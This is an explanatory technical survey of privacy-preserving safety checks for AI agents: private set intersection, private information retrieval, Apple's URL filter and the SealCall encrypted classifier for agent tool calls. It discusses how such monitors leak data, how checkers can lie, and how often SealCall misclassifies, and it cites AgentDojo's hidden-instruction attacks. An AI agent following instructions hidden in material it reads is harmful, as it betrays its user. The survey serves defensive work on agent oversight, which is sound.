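The method Google chose for checking passwords builds on work from 1999. It relies on the fact that if you raise a number to one power and then another, the order doesn't matter. For example, 2 cubed is 8, and 8 to the fifth power is 32,768. Starting with the fifth power gives 32, and 32 cubed is also 32,768.

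With ordinary numbers, anyone could reverse this by taking roots. Google's version does the arithmetic with points on an elliptic curve instead, and nobody knows a practical way for today's computers to work out a secret power from the result.

Suppose Alice wants to know whether e is in Bob's set.

1. Bob hashes each of his five items to a point on the curve and raises it to a secret power. Cryptographers call this blinding.
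2. Alice hashes e in the same way and raises it to a secret power of her own, which she picks at random for this query. She sends the result to Bob.
3. Bob raises Alice's value to his secret power and sends it back, along with his five blinded items.
4. Alice removes her own power. This leaves e blinded with Bob's power alone.
5. She looks for that value among Bob's five and finds it, so e is in his set.

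Bob can't tell that Alice asked about e, because her secret power makes the value she sends look random. Without Bob's secret power, Alice can't read his other four items or test guesses against them on her own, since each guess needs another reply from Bob.

The exchange is an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF). A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn an input into random-looking output. In the oblivious version, one party supplies the input and receives the output, the other supplies the key, and neither learns what the other supplied. Thomas and colleagues assume in their security argument that both parties are semi-honest.

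### Google's check for stolen passwords

In February 2019 Google released Password Checkup, a Chrome extension that warned people when they logged in with a stolen username and password. Its database held more than 4 billion stolen pairs, or 3.36 billion after Google standardized the usernames.

The blinded database was about 110 GB, far too much to send to a user at each login. Google therefore divided it into 65,536 slices according to the first two bytes of each pair's hash. The extension sent the first two bytes of the user's hash along with the blinded hash, and Google returned the corresponding slice, which was still more than a megabyte. The extension then made the comparison itself, so the protocol didn't reveal to Google whether there was a match.

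The two bytes leak some information about the username and password. Thomas and colleagues estimated that each prefix matches 357,000 to 476,000 of the username and password pairs in use worldwide. But some of those pairs are much more likely than others, which let Li and colleagues guess passwords from prefixes. The username-only prefix that Google planned to adopt instead would shrink the anonymity set to about 60,000 usernames and double the time the user's computer spends hashing.

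When a prefix is used, the blinding mainly protects the database. Have I Been Pwned doesn't use PSI and returns ordinary hashes, which anyone can try to crack. Google's users instead get blinded entries that are useless unless one matches, so Google could check exact pairs of usernames and passwords without revealing other people's logins. It also made guessing harder by using a deliberately slow hash that needs 256 MB of memory.

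In the first four weeks, 667,716 people installed the extension and it checked about 21 million logins. It found stolen credentials in 316,531 of them, or 1.5%. The rate was 0.2% on government sites and 6.3% on entertainment sites. Users changed their password after 26% of the warnings, and 94% of the new passwords were at least as strong as the old ones. Wright and Mooney noted in *Protecting Accounts from Credential Stuffing* (2020) that Google was building the check into Chrome by March 2020.

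The extension also sent Google statistics that included some of what the cryptography was hiding. It reported when a lookup led to a warning, what the user did next, and the domain of the login page. Google left out user identifiers, so it couldn't link the reports to each other, and it told users about the collection in advance. But the password check didn't need the domain, which may be the most sensitive part for an agent's user. A checker that adopts PSI still has to limit what its software sends by other routes.

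### Speed, cost and agents

Password Checkup's median check took 8.5 seconds, and one in ten took more than 18. The slow hash took about half the time, and the download took most of the rest. People can tolerate this delay because they can keep browsing and change the password later. But an agent's check has to finish before the agent acts, and Copilot Studio allows one second for it.

Running the service in 2019 cost about $0.19 per 1,000 checks, or roughly 17 cents per user per year. Sending data made up 94% of that cost. Google now charges businesses more, $0.50, to look up 1,000 plain web addresses, although that is a price rather than an operating cost. Shortening the prefix by one bit would have doubled the anonymity set, but it would also have nearly doubled the cost and doubled the network delay.

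An address blocklist should take much less work to search than a password database. Safe Browsing's list had around a thousandth as many entries in 2022. The slow hash may also be unnecessary if the checker doesn't much mind people testing guesses against its list. But agents would need checks far more often. The average user of Password Checkup logged in about 18 times a week, while the research agent in Jeong and colleagues' study opened about 146 addresses for a single prompt.

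No company appears to have documented using PSI for an agent's safety check. PSI could in principle replace a hostname or address lookup, but no one seems to have published measurements of how fast it would be for an agent.

### What the result gives away

PSI protects the inputs during the comparison, but it doesn't limit what a party can infer from the result, which always reveals something about the other party's data. In *Beyond the Output*, Raguso, Falzon and colleagues (2026) argue that security definitions should cover such inferences, because a protocol can meet the usual definition and still let one party reconstruct the other's data.

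Many protocols also disclose more than the intended result. *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) lists three that reveal how many items the two sets have in common and how many they contain altogether, including Google's Private Join and Compute and Meta's Private-ID. Other protocols reveal the size of each party's set. If an agent checked a day's addresses in one batch, the size would show how many pages it had opened. Checking them one at a time would not hide the number, because the checker could count the queries.

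Meta's protocol for matching records by several identifiers at once, such as a name and an email address, reveals more than sizes. To save computation, it also reveals which records share values, though not the values themselves. Raguso and colleagues showed that a single run could let one party reconstruct part of the other's records. They tested this on synthetic data. After they reported the leak in early 2026, the protocol's developers acknowledged it and said that no production system was using the protocol.

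A single count of common items is usually much safer than a list of them, but Guo, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* that a party seeing many counts can sometimes work out who is in the other party's set. They simulated three realistic uses of PSI and identified between 2.0 and 72.7 members on average.

The attack did better when it accounted for who was likely to be in the set. In a simulation of COVID-19 contact tracing, where people with a fever or a cough are more likely to be infected, it identified 25.9 infected patients' tokens (the anonymous codes that phones exchange) over 135 runs of the protocol.

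The advertising results were more modest. *Birds of a Feather Leak Together*, a summary of the research (Tiwari, 2024), reports that in 15 to 60 runs the attacker identified only 2.0 to 7.5 of the 512 to 2,048 people of interest, but made no mistakes about them. In a system that allowed only one run a day, the attacker could still correctly identify four to eight people after 30 days.

Jiang, Du and Yan of TikTok then developed more efficient attacks in *AnonPSI* (2023). They tested the attacks on advertising records from the Chinese shopping site Taobao and on Israeli data about 255,668 people who had taken COVID-19 tests. One attack allows some errors in order to classify more people. With 10 runs, it classified few people and was wrong about 12% to 16% of the time, but with 50 runs it classified most people and was wrong about 6% of the time.

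Falzon and Tang extended this work to Private Join and Compute, which combines numbers that both parties attach to the common items. A party that followed the protocol exactly could discover which items were in the other's database and the private numbers attached to them. Falzon and Tang found that even without planning an attack, someone doing ordinary data analysis over a long period could collect enough results to do the same.

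These experiments mostly assume that the other party's data stay the same between runs. That assumption is realistic for last year's sales records but less so for a phishing blocklist, which changes by the minute.

In all this work, the attacker is the party that receives the result. In a single-item blocklist check, that is the user's software, so the checker is exposed. The user would be exposed if the checker received the result instead. For example, a company might have a security service count how often the company's agents visited sites on a secret list. The service would choose the list and see the counts, like the attacker in Guo and colleagues' work.

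### False inputs and the proposed defenses

PSI also doesn't check whether the inputs are genuine. According to the documentation for Google's *Private Join and Compute*, the protocol can't stop a party from making up its input or changing it between runs. Google advises users to consider whether either party has a reason to lie, and suggests outside controls such as code audits.

A party can defeat the purpose of revealing only a count by making up its input. If it submits a set with a single item, it learns from a count of one that the other party has that item. Some protocols, such as Apple's, therefore return a count only if it exceeds a threshold. Google's documentation suggested removing unusual values and adding noise, but Falzon and Tang designed attacks that use no unusual values, and one that still works when the noise is small.

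Limiting the number of runs helps against attacks that need many of them. Jiang and colleagues cite a service that allows 15 queries a day. Raguso and colleagues warn that a limit based on the best attack known today may be too high once attacks improve. They also warn that someone can get around a limit by opening several accounts. Strict limits would also be awkward for agents, since a research agent could use up 15 queries on the first few pages of a task.

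Random noise makes each count less informative. The usual technique, differential privacy, adds enough noise that the result would look much the same whether or not any one person was in the data. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, this noise made the attack less effective, but the protection weakened as the attacker collected more results.

Another way to add noise is to put fake entries into the sets before comparing them. *PrivacyGo* (2025), a system for measuring advertising, has both parties do this so that the size of the intersection is partly random. This works only if both parties add the fake entries correctly, so *PrivacyGo* uses secure hardware to confirm that each is running the agreed code. *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* also proposes fake entries, but only for semi-honest parties.

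Raguso and colleagues also discuss a system that makes each party commit to its set publicly and prove that it uses the same set in every run. This prevents a party from changing its input to learn what it wants, but it doesn't prevent inference from valid inputs. A checker that updates its blocklist every few minutes would also have to keep making new commitments.

### Lists that users can't inspect

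PSI hides the checker's list from users, including those who want to know whether the list is fair. This became a public controversy in August 2021, when Apple proposed using a form of PSI to check photos uploaded to iCloud against a hidden list of known child sexual abuse images. The system would have compared hashes of the photos with hashes on the list and revealed the matching photos to Apple only after an account passed a set number of matches.

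Critics objected that nobody outside could see what was on the list. A government might pressure Apple to add political images, for instance, and users would have no way to tell. Apple postponed the plan within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022.

Publishing the list wasn't a good answer, since it would have helped people who share such images to avoid detection. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, looked for ways to make a hidden list accountable while keeping it hidden. They designed cryptographic protocols for three kinds of public verification:

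- Outside groups, such as child-safety organizations, can certify that they approve the list.
- The company can prove that a particular lawful image isn't on it.
- Users eventually find out if the system wrongly matched one of their photos.

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published code for Apple's system as *public-verification* (2021). Scheffler and colleagues didn't claim that this would settle the dispute. Certification only helps people who trust the certifiers, and a proof that one image is absent doesn't cover images nobody asked about. But certification does make secret additions riskier, because either the certifiers would have to approve them or the company would have to use an unapproved list.

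The same techniques could be useful for a hidden blocklist of websites. Outsiders could at least partly audit Safe Browsing because browsers downloaded its hash prefixes, which let Gerbet and colleagues find the orphans on Yandex's lists. Blinding the entries would prevent that kind of audit. People could still query addresses one at a time, but the basic protocol doesn't force a checker to use the same list for everyone, so a clean answer for an auditor wouldn't prove much about another user's list.

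A bad entry on an agent's blocklist would usually do less harm than one on Apple's. The agent would fail to open a page, and the user could notice and complain, whereas Apple's system would have reported matches to Apple. But security products often report blocked actions to administrators for investigation. If those reports also reach the checker, it could add innocent sites to the blocklist to track their visitors, as Gerbet and colleagues warned about Safe Browsing.

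## Private information retrieval

Private information retrieval (PIR) lets someone fetch an entry from a database without revealing to the server which entry they fetched. In a safety check, the database is the checker's blocklist, and the entry shows whether an address is on it. PIR can protect the address being checked, such as a password-reset link or the hostname of a company's private wiki, but the checker can still see where the query came from. A relay hides that source but lets the checker read the query.

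PIR also gives the checker less protection than PSI, which keeps the rest of the list secret from the user. Ordinary PIR may let the user see entries they didn't ask for. Preventing this takes a stricter variant called symmetric PIR, according to Apple's documentation for its PIR software, copied on Ecosyste.ms. The difference hardly matters for a list of phishing sites but matters a lot for a database of stolen passwords.

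The simplest private lookup is to download the whole list and search it on the user's machine. *Announcing Swift Homomorphic Encryption* (Boemer, Tarbe and Rishi) calls this the trivial form of PIR and considers it feasible only for small databases that seldom change. Phishing lists change constantly, so a PIR scheme is worth using only if it uses fewer resources than repeatedly downloading the list.

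### A lookup with two servers

Chor, Goldreich, Kushilevitz and Sudan introduced PIR in 1995. Their simplest scheme uses two servers that hold identical copies of the list and don't communicate with each other. Suppose the list covers four websites, with a 1 for each unsafe site and a 0 for each safe one.

| Website | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The user's software wants to know about website 3.

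1. The software flips a coin for each website to pick a random group. Say it gets websites 2 and 4.
2. It sends that group to server A.
3. It sends server B the same group with website 3 switched, which means adding it if it was missing and removing it if it was there. Server B therefore receives websites 2, 3 and 4.
4. Each server adds up the entries in its group and replies only "odd" or "even". Server A's total is 1, which is odd. Server B's total is 2, which is even.
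5. Websites 2 and 4 count toward both totals, so only website 3 can make the replies differ. They do differ, so its entry must be 1 and the site is unsafe.

Server A receives a random group chosen independently of website 3. Server B's group is also random, because adding a website to a random group, or removing it if it is already there, gives another random group. All 16 possible groups are equally likely whichever site the user is interested in, so neither server could identify the site from its own group, even with unlimited computing power. But if the two servers compared their groups, they would find that the groups differ only in website 3.

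In this simple version, each request marks every website on the list as in or out of the group, so with 3 million entries the software would send each server about 375 KB to get back one bit. Chor and colleagues also gave a two-server scheme in which the traffic grows only with the cube root of the list's length.

A real blocklist contains addresses rather than numbered websites, so the user's software hashes an address to find which slot of a table it would be in, privately retrieves that slot's contents, and checks whether they include the address.

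In two-server PIR, the servers need separate owners who won't collude. Dara and Muralidhara (2016), in *Privacy Preserving Architectures for Collaborative Intrusion Detection*, describe checking web addresses against a security company's records as a classic use for PIR. But they prefer single-server schemes because it is hard to prove that two servers owned by the same cloud provider aren't colluding.

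### A lookup with one server

Chor and colleagues proved that if a single server has unlimited computing power, no private scheme does fundamentally better than sending the whole list. Single-server PIR avoids this limit by relying on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. Most versions use homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it can't read.

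To ask about website 3 in the same list, the user's software encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 and sends them to the server. The server multiplies each one by the matching entry and adds the results:

0 × 0 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

The server does all this without decrypting anything, so its result is an encrypted 1, which only the user's software can read. The encryption is randomized, so even the three encrypted zeros look different from one another, and the server can't tell where the 1 is. Practical schemes compress the query so that the software doesn't have to send one encrypted number per entry.

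The server has to include every entry in the calculation. If it could skip website 2, its operator would learn that the user hadn't asked about it. The server's work therefore doubles when the list doubles in length, whereas an ordinary server goes straight to the right entry. In their talk on Apple's use of the technique, *Apple's Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale*, Rishi and Mughees (2025) attributed the large amount of computation to this encrypted work on every entry.

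The server can avoid reading the whole database for every query if some of the work is done in advance. *Fast Protocols for Secret-Key Private Information Retrieval* (Chen, 2026) describes a 2023 result in which the server first encodes the database, then reads only a tiny part of the encoded version for each query. The encoded version is larger than the original and takes even more computation to prepare. The alternative is to give the user's software some information about the database before it sends any queries.

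### Checklist

Educated Guesswork's *ELI15* mentions private information retrieval (PIR) as one possible solution to the privacy problem in Safe Browsing. *Private Blocklist Lookups with Checklist* (Kogan and Corrigan-Gibbs, 2021) describes a PIR system for Safe Browsing, called Checklist, and a version of Firefox modified to use it. Checklist has two servers, and neither learns anything about the address being checked as long as they don't collude.

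Checklist builds on a type of scheme that prepares information before lookups. One server gives the user's software the odd-or-even totals for many random groups of entries. To look up website 3, the software chooses a group that contains it and asks the other server for the total of the rest of the group. Comparing the two totals reveals website 3's entry. The software takes some extra steps so that the missing website doesn't stand out. Each group's size is roughly the square root of the list's, so with a list of 3 million entries, the second server reads fewer than 2,000 entries per lookup.

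Unlike the encoding that Chen describes, this approach doesn't increase the server's storage, according to the summary of Kogan's thesis, *The power and limits of preprocessing in cryptography*. The user's software doesn't have to store the whole blocklist either. The totals computed in advance go out of date when the list changes, but the published code for *Checklist* includes a technique for updating them.

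Checklist used 3.3 times as much data and 9.8 times as much server computation as ordinary Safe Browsing. The best earlier two-server PIR would still have needed 6.7 times as much server computation as Checklist. An ordinary blocklist lookup takes very little computation, so ten times as much might be cheap for a company that sells an agent to a few thousand customers, but the same increase would cost Google far more because its bill is already much larger.

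Google would also need another company to run the second server. Fastly runs its relay, but that is a smaller job because Fastly only forwards encrypted messages. The operator of a PIR server needs an up-to-date copy of the blocklist and has to do part of the computation. A checker that treats its list as a trade secret might not want to share it.

### Cheaper schemes with one server

SimplePIR, from 2023, made single-server lookups much faster. One processor core can process about 10 GB of the database per second, nearly as fast as the machine can read its memory. At that rate, a 100 MB blocklist would take about a hundredth of a second, so server time is no longer a serious obstacle for lists of that size.

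The remaining problem is the amount of data transferred. Before using SimplePIR on a 1 GB database, the user's software has to download a 121 MB summary, known as a hint. Each query then takes another 242 KB. The hint grows with the square root of the database's size, so it is proportionally larger for small databases. Gerbet and colleagues found that full hashes for Google's unsafe addresses would have taken 19.1 MB in 2015. A hint for a list that size would be about 17 MB, so the software could download the whole list instead for about the same amount of data.

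The SimplePIR paper reports better figures for a related task, checking that websites' certificates appear in public logs. Its method combines a SimplePIR variant that has a smaller hint with a compact way of storing the list. It needed 16 MB of downloads per week and 1.5 KB per connection, 13 times as much data as Chrome's existing method, which gives weaker privacy.

Hints are less attractive when the database changes often. SimplePIR's preparation depends on the contents of the database, though not on which entry the user wants, according to a correction in the notes to an episode of Zero Knowledge, a cryptography podcast. A checker that adds phishing sites every few minutes would therefore have to keep updating everyone's hints.

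YPIR, from 2024, removes the hint that SimplePIR clients must download. On a 32 GB database, YPIR was nearly as fast as SimplePIR and used 2.5 MB per query, while SimplePIR used 1.5 MB per query plus a 724 MB hint. YPIR is better for someone who makes a few lookups in a list that changes often, but 2.5 MB is still a lot of data for checking one web address.

Piano, another private information retrieval scheme, reduces the server's work. The user's software goes through the whole database once and keeps a small summary, after which the server reads only a small part of the database for each query. Plinko, a later scheme, updates the summaries with less computation. The first pass through the database could be acceptable for an agent that runs all day on the same computer, but it would be wasteful for one that starts on a fresh cloud machine for each task.

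Researchers are still working on private retrieval from large databases that keep changing. *A Sharded PIR Design for the Ethereum State* (Atiia, May 2026) proposes a way for people to read data about the Ethereum blockchain without revealing what they look up. The design divides the database into smaller pieces, called shards, as Apple's web filter can also do.

### Apple's URL filter

In 2025, Apple added web address filtering to its iPhone and Mac software. A developer, such as a company that makes parental controls, supplies the blocklist and runs the server. Apple's operating system checks each address, and the developer's app never sees the traffic. Apple had already used private information retrieval in iOS 18 to identify callers without revealing their phone numbers to the server.

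The filter starts with a Bloom filter, a summary of the blocklist stored on the user's device. This is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an address, the developer runs it through several hash functions, each of which picks a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test an address, the device runs it through the same functions and checks the bits at the resulting positions. If any bit is 0, the address can't be on the list. If all of them are 1, the address may be on the list, or it may be a false alarm because other addresses set those bits.

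Apple's *Filter and tunnel network traffic with NetworkExtension* and Apple's *NEURLFilterManager* together describe a check as follows:

1. The operating system generates shorter variants of the address, as Safe Browsing does. Apple's example address produces 48.
2. It tests every variant against the Bloom filter.
3. If none match, the page loads and the device sends nothing.
4. If any match, the device encrypts a PIR query and sends it to the developer's server through a relay that Apple runs. It includes an anonymous token to show that it is allowed to use the service.
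5. The server computes an encrypted answer. The device decrypts it and blocks the page if the address is on the list.

Apple's *URL filters* states that the system can handle lists of millions of addresses. The Bloom filter makes this practical. Meshkov writes in *Apple's attempt at system-wide filtering API* that a query is around 30 KB and a lookup takes over 100 milliseconds even in ideal conditions. He is the chief technology officer of AdGuard, an ad-blocker maker that had built its own server for Apple's system. If the research agent that opened 146 addresses had to send a separate query for each of 48 variants of every address, it would send about 7,000 queries and 210 MB of data per task, but with a good Bloom filter it might send only a few queries.

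A lookup of 100 milliseconds would also fit within Copilot Studio's one-second limit, unlike Google's check for stolen passwords.

Developers can choose whether the filter fails open or closed. A participant in the developer forum thread *URL Filters not activating on iOS 27 beta* explains that this choice applies to addresses that match the Bloom filter when the server is unreachable. Most pages would therefore load normally even if the filter failed closed, because they never match.

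Some consumer products already use the system, including the ad blocker Wipr 2, which members of a privacy forum discuss in *Wipr 2 uses Apple's new 'URL Filters'*. Apple must first approve each developer's server, and at the time of Meshkov's article AdGuard had been waiting more than a month for approval.

An AI agent on a Mac wouldn't automatically get this protection. The operating system checks requests that programs make through Apple's web software, but a program with its own networking code has to query the filter about each address and act on the result. The filter also doesn't protect an agent that runs on someone else's cloud servers.

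### What the server can still learn

PIR hides the address inside the encrypted query, but some information can escape in other ways, such as through sharding. Searching the whole list for every query is slow, so Apple lets developers divide it into shards. The device works out from the address which shard to search, and tells the server. Meshkov warns that with enough shards, one might contain a single URL, and the server could then tell from the shard number what the user was checking. Apple could prevent this by setting a minimum shard size.

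A shard number works much like a short hash prefix, so it could help the server guess popular addresses. With 1,024 shards, it reveals as much as the first 10 bits of a hash. But a relay and anonymous tokens make it harder for the server to link shard numbers from the same user.

Apple has published a remedy for a similar leak in its photo app, which can identify landmarks by privately searching a database on Apple's servers. To save work, the phone tells the server which cluster of similar images to search, and this could reveal something about the photo. Rishi and Mughees explain that phones therefore send fake queries for other clusters, send their queries at random times and use a relay. These measures put a mathematical limit on how much the server can learn from the clusters.

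For a database of 3.2 million items, Rishi and Mughees compared Apple's system with Tiptoe, an earlier private search system that relies on encryption alone. With 10,000 processor cores, Tiptoe would answer 909 queries per second and use about 17.4 MB per query. Apple's system would answer more than 25,000 per second and use 0.56 MB per query, even including the fake queries. The test involved finding the most similar entry in a collection of text, which is a different task from looking up an exact address. Apple's presentation of the URL filter doesn't mention fake queries, and random delays would be less practical there because a page can't load until the check is finished.

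Anonymous tokens may not fully hide the user. Meshkov points out that the same developer runs both the service that issues the tokens and the server that accepts them. The issuer knows the user's account, so a dishonest developer may be able to link a token to a person. The tokens are disguised, which should prevent direct matching, but a developer could still try to match them by timing or by giving someone a unique key. Meshkov concludes that users' anonymity depends on how the developer sets up the system.

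The mere existence of a query reveals something, because the device sends one only when an address matches the Bloom filter. A query to a server that lists gambling sites therefore suggests that somebody has just tried to open one of them. The developer can't easily tell who, but Apple's relay can see the device's network address and where it is forwarding the query, so it could work out that a particular device probably tried to open a page on that developer's list.

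False alarms weaken this inference. If a Bloom filter wrongly matched one variant in 10,000, and each page's address had 48 variants, about one page in 200 would cause an unnecessary query. For someone who never gambles, every query would be a false alarm. A more accurate filter would save data, but each remaining query would be stronger evidence that the user had opened a listed page.

A dishonest developer could add an innocent site to Apple's Bloom filter to try to track the site's visitors, as it could with Safe Browsing's local list. It would learn much less from Apple's system, because the resulting queries would arrive encrypted, through a relay, and mixed with queries about other sites, unless it had put the site alone in a shard.

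### Wrong answers

A PIR server can't read the query, but it can still return a false answer. In the four-website example, if server A replied "even" instead of "odd", the two replies would match and the user's software would treat website 3 as safe. Ordinary PIR gives the software no way to detect the error.

A dishonest server may also learn what a user asked about from how the user reacts. Suppose it corrupts only the entry for one website. If the user's software then reports an error or repeats the query, the server can infer, without breaking the encryption, that the user was asking about that website. An agent's reactions could be quite visible, for example if it notifies an administrator whenever it can't open a page.

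Authenticated PIR, which Colombo, Nikitin and colleagues introduced in 2023, prevents this. The user's software either gets the genuine entry or detects the tampering and stops, without revealing which entry it requested. With several servers, the software can detect a wrong answer as long as at least one server is honest. With one server, it needs a short fingerprint of the whole database from another source.

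In a test on a directory of 3.5 million encryption keys, the two-server version took under 1.2 seconds of one core's time, about the same as ordinary PIR. The single-server versions needed 30 to 100 times the resources of the best ordinary ones. A checker would also have to publish a new fingerprint whenever it changed its list.

If everyone gets the same fingerprint, it also prevents the checker from secretly giving one user a different list. The basic form of PSI doesn't prevent this. However, authenticated PIR proves only that an entry matches the published list, so if the checker has listed a harmless site by mistake, the software will still receive the incorrect entry.

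Apple's URL filter gives developers almost no information about how a device responds. An app can't find out whether its own filter has blocked a page or even checked one. Meshkov considers this a fault because it makes the filter very hard to debug, but it also denies dishonest developers an easy way to see those responses.

Apple has since made an exception for supervised devices, which an organization manages. These can send reports of blocked addresses to a server named in the filter's settings. When a developer wanted similar statistics from ordinary users' devices, an Apple engineer replied in *Using URL Filter + Packet Tunnel Provider for blocked URL statistics* that this was "not compatible with Apple's privacy goals for general users." A company that runs agents on supervised Macs could use the reports to investigate incidents. Sending them to the checker, however, would reveal the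 addresses that PIR had hidden from it.

### What the checker gives up

PIR prevents checkers from using the queries they receive to improve their protection. text/plain's *First Look* (2025), a blog post by someone who works on Microsoft's Defender security product, lists what a security company would lose by adopting Apple's filter. The company could no longer discover new suspicious addresses from users' queries or see which addresses were popular enough to rescan first. It also couldn't take into account the redirects that led to a page, which attackers use to hide malicious sites from scanners.

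text/plain also objected that the filter could only allow or block a page, with no option to warn the user, and that a security team couldn't tell which device had made a query. The reports from supervised devices partly answer the last complaint. Apple's current documentation also lets developers choose which parts of an address to compare, so a filter can now look for the same path on many different domains. The lists themselves still don't support wildcards.

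The blog post calls the design brilliant and recommends it for parental controls. Its main reservation is that phishing and malware also seriously violate privacy, so a filter that keeps the user's queries private but misses an attack may leave the user with less privacy overall.

Apple's filter may miss many short-lived attacks because devices can update the Bloom filter at most once every 45 minutes. Meshkov calls that quite good, while text/plain lists it as a limitation. For phishing, text/plain seems right, because so many attack sites last only minutes. Updating the server more often wouldn't help much, because until a device has the new Bloom filter, it will usually treat a newly listed address as safe without checking it with the server.

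Sending a PIR query for every unfamiliar page would fix this. Google's real-time checks already cover every unfamiliar page, but they send hash prefixes instead of PIR queries. With Apple's design, each page would need at least one 30 KB query, and perhaps dozens to cover all the variants of its URL. This overhead would add up faster for an agent that opens over a hundred pages for one task than for a person.

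Even a faster PIR scheme could only look up listed items, so it couldn't be used to evaluate a whole action such as sending an email. To evaluate one privately, the checker would have to run a classifier on the encrypted text.

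## Confidential classification of whole actions

A list lookup can't settle every check. For example, Luo and colleagues describe an office agent that may read internal price lists but must send a customer only the public version of a quotation. The public and internal versions would both go to the same address through the same email tool, and neither the address nor the tool belongs on a blocklist. Even the text of the email may not be enough to settle the check, because another user could legitimately ask the agent to send the internal prices to an auditor.

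The checker therefore needs the user's request and part of the agent's history as well as the email. Copilot Studio sends all of this in readable form. Luo and colleagues designed SealCall, in which the checker computes a risk score from an encrypted description of the action.

### Confidentiality and integrity

Input confidentiality means that the checker can't read what it is judging. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of secure hardware for agents, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) apply the term to users' prompts, retrieved documents and the inputs to tools. Integrity is the assurance that the promised check ran with the intended code.

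A system can keep a user's data confidential without proving that it ran the check correctly. For example, a checker that receives only encrypted data could skip the calculation and return a made-up score. A checker could also prove that it ran the right program while reading everything the user sent.

### How SealCall works

SealCall divides the work among three domains. The agent execution domain runs the agent and supplies the proposed tool call. The user control domain contains a trusted controller, software that reads the whole context, holds the decryption key and decides whether the tool may run. The audit service domain is the checker, which does not have the key and cannot release the call.

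1. The controller shortens the context. It keeps the user's task and the proposed call, then looks through the history for earlier appearances of the call's arguments, such as the customer's address. It keeps a short passage around some of these and notes where each came from. In tests this cut the text to about a fifth of its length.
2. A small language model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The controller adds facts such as the tool's name and whether each argument first appeared in the user's task or in the history. A trained formula condenses everything into 128 or 256 numbers.
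3. The controller encrypts these numbers and sends them to the checker.
4. The checker compares them, still encrypted, with the numbers for up to 32 known unsafe actions, and returns the encrypted similarity scores.
5. The controller decrypts the scores and blocks the call if the highest one reaches a threshold.
6. If the score is low enough, the controller confirms that the call hasn't changed since the check, then lets the tool run. SealCall fails closed, so a late or missing answer also blocks the call.

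The similarity score is a dot product, which multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. Suppose SealCall used only two numbers per action. If the proposed call were (0.6, 0.8) and a known unsafe action were (0.8, 0.6), the score would be 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. If the known action were (0.8, −0.6) instead, the score would be 0.

This calculation suits homomorphic encryption because it needs only multiplication and addition. Finding the highest score and comparing it with a threshold are much harder on encrypted data, so the controller does both after decryption.

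The controller has to encrypt the embedding even though it looks like a meaningless list of numbers. Luo and colleagues cite earlier research that recovered much of the original text from embeddings.

### How well it judges

Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 proposed tool calls, of which 535 were unsafe. The calls came from the public collections AgentDojo, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and AgentHarm, where the user's own request is malicious.

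SealCall's mean F1 score was 0.840 out of a possible 1. F1 is high only if both precision (the share of blocked calls that were unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe calls that the system blocked) are high. Together with the other published figures, this score implies a precision of about 85% and a recall of about 83%.

Calls that send messages were harder to classify. Luo and colleagues tuned one version of SealCall to block 10% of safe calls, but in the test it blocked 15% of all safe calls and 26% of the safe calls that sent something. At that rate, it would block about one in four legitimate emails from an office agent.

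Encryption isn't to blame for these errors. In 760 comparisons, the encrypted calculation always led to the same decision as the unencrypted one. The scoring method matters much more, as a comparison of three methods on the same inputs shows:

| Scoring method | Mean F1 | Safe calls blocked | Time for encrypted scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SealCall's similarity to unsafe examples | 0.840 | 11.2% | 0.176 s |
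| Logistic regression | 0.913 | 8.9% | 0.043 s |
| Support vector machine | 0.905 | 5.2% | 15.267 s |

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It was more accurate than SealCall's own method and four times as fast. SealCall's method has the advantage of showing an investigator which unsafe example a blocked call resembled, but the same three-domain design would work with logistic regression.

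Even the better scores may be weak evidence that these systems can judge authorization. A classifier given only the tool's name reached an F1 of 0.846 in the version tuned to block 10% of safe calls, while SealCall reached 0.812. Evidently some tools appear mostly in unsafe calls in these collections, so a system can score well by learning which tools those are.

Luo and colleagues therefore built 80 cases in which the tool's name didn't indicate whether the call was safe. Each case had two versions with the same proposed call and history, but the user had authorized different things, for example who could receive the data or for what purpose. The call was safe in one version and unsafe in the other. Each version came in two wordings, so every case required four decisions. Neither SealCall nor any other classifier tested, including logistic regression, got all four right in any case, while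 random guessing would have done so in about five.

The cases are artificial and use only two basic sentence patterns, but the texts contained the information needed for each decision, since a simple program written for those patterns got every one right. The quotation example requires the same judgment. SealCall can protect the company's prices from the checker, but there is no evidence that it can tell whether the user allowed the agent to send them.

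SealCall coped well with rewording. When Luo and colleagues had an AI model reword 100 tasks without changing their meaning, its F1 score stayed between 0.785 and 0.791.

### What it costs and what still shows

Encrypted scoring took 0.176 seconds on average, about 9,000 times longer than the roughly 19 microseconds needed to score the same numbers unencrypted on the user's own machine. But the controller spends about 0.49 seconds preparing the numbers either way, so encryption lengthens the whole check by only roughly a third, to about 0.66 seconds.

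These times exclude network delay. Even so, one check in 20 took more than about 1.16 seconds, which would exceed Copilot Studio's one-second limit. Each query is 331 KB, around ten times as large as a query to Apple's URL filter.

The checker still sees when each query arrives, how large it is and how many reference examples the calculation uses. The agent's later activity may also reveal part of the task if the checker can observe it in some other way.

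Luo and colleagues assume a semi-honest checker. A malicious one could return a properly encrypted but false score, and the controller could not detect it. SealCall therefore provides input confidentiality but not integrity. The design doesn't fully protect the checker either, because a controller that sends suitable queries can work out the reference examples from the similarity scores.

### What remains of the case for outsourcing

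The argument for an outside checker is that a specialist sees attacks on many customers and can keep its examples up to date. SealCall weakens this argument because, as with PIR, the checker can't discover new attacks from queries it can't read. And once the checker has the examples, it could just send them to the user.

Luo and colleagues timed a configuration with 16 examples of 256 numbers each, which would take up about 16 KB without encryption, a twentieth of the size of one encrypted query. The checker could send out new examples every day, as antivirus companies do, and never receive a query. Keeping the examples secret is a weak reason to refuse, since the controller can recover them anyway.

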